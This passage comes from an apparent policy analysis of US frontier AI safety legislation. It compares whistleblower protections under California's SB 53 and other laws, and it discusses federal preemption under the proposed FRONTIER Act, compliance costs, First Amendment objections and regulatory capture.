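Without mandatory audits, enforcement in California depends heavily on insiders. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly.

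The court rules favour employees. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

These special protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while working on an unrelated product may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The special protections apply to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. A contract like OpenAI's old exit agreements might therefore discourage someone from speaking publicly, even if it could not stop them from reporting to the state.

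New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law gives some protection. The FRONTIER Act also lacks one, whereas its predecessor, the draft Great American AI Act, would have banned retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A separate Senate bill, Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would provide this protection. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

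### Whether Washington should override the states

President Trump's order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard". It warned of "50 discordant State" standards, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order alone cannot override a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or a statute. An earlier attempt at a statute failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

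The FRONTIER Act is narrower than that ban. It would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that risk, and incident reporting. States would keep their general consumer-protection and civil-rights laws, rules to protect children, and control over their own use of AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the act targets. Lawyers could still challenge that reading by arguing that a law passed in 2025 does not impose a "new" duty.

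The case for one national rule rests on cost and consistency. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. But the three main ones use the same computing threshold and almost identical definitions. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) concludes that they already amount to "essentially a national framework". A company can meet all three reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency. All three laws also let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. Inconsistency is therefore a weak objection to these laws, though it would become a stronger one if California adopted its November recommendations and other states chose different standards.

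Preemption could leave gaps that the sponsors may not have intended. The bill's main duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its limit on state power covers anyone who builds an AI model. A developer that trained a dangerous model with half that much computing power would have no duties under the federal act, and states could not impose their own safety-reporting rules on that developer. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods allowed smaller training runs to produce equally capable models.

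The bill also leaves a gap in timing. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but the bill sets no similar delay for preemption. As introduced, it could stop California from enforcing its own framework requirement months before the federal one began. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties start.

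The critics are divided on federal legislation. The coalition's letter asked for a federal floor, and Newsom also wants Congress to adopt California's recommendations or treat them as a minimum. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reports that Public Citizen called the Great American AI Act a "disastrous proposal". The House Democrats' AI commission opposed that draft within hours. Yet according to Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the letter's signatories, called the FRONTIER Act "very much a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained. A group that wants outside verification may accept some preemption to get it nationwide.

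Civil-rights groups have more to lose from a broad override of state law, because they rely on state discrimination and consumer laws. Damon Hewitt's essay in the collection by Akinwumi and colleagues calls state law critical to holding technology companies accountable and protecting civil rights. The FRONTIER Act mostly leaves those laws in place. However, its ban on state incident-reporting rules covers "safety or security incidents" without clearly limiting them to catastrophes. The ban might therefore block a state from requiring developers to report cases in which a chatbot encouraged an adult's suicide.

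California also uses preemption at the state level. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The legislature evidently saw value in uniform rules across the state.

### Cost, compelled speech and capture

A bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents of SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce among those that wanted amendments. Anthropic supported the bill. The enacted law leaves out the third-party audits and "kill switch" in earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

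Disclosure is fairly cheap for a company that already publishes a framework. Even a $10 million compliance programme would take only 2% of revenue at a developer just above SB 53's $500 million threshold. The FRONTIER Act could be a greater burden on a young company with large investments and few customers. Three years of the same programme would cost $30 million, against minimum revenue of $50 million, though such a company would have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Audits and delayed releases would cost more than paperwork, and nobody can estimate their cost well until a law specifies what the auditors must do.

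Another objection is that disclosure laws force companies to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. US courts let governments require some factual, uncontroversial information about a product, but they are stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social-media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. An AI developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are just as contested.

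The reply to the speech objection is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, including facts about their products such as whether they ran a test and what the result was. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can redact trade secrets. Confidential incident reports are even easier to defend because many industries already send similar reports to regulators. A requirement to publish a judgement that a model was "acceptably safe" would be easier to challenge. Mandatory testing regulates conduct, so it may raise fewer speech problems than a law that relies only on disclosure.

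Critics from opposite sides warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its advantage. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan. High thresholds spare start-ups the cost of such rules, but they also give the regulated companies a good deal of influence, because those few firms will have most of the expertise and the strongest reason to attend every meeting.

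The removal of New York's audit requirement is evidence for the other kind of capture, in which companies weaken a rule before it takes effect. In *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, written before the amendments, the Reason Foundation worried instead about how much authority the act gave state officials. Officials with wide discretion can also be captured, or use it against companies they dislike. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit both risks by requiring written reasons for emergency orders, reports to Congress and a yearly GAO review of whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. But the bill also lets a political appointee chosen by the Commerce Secretary decide who receives a verifier's licence, so much would depend on that choice.
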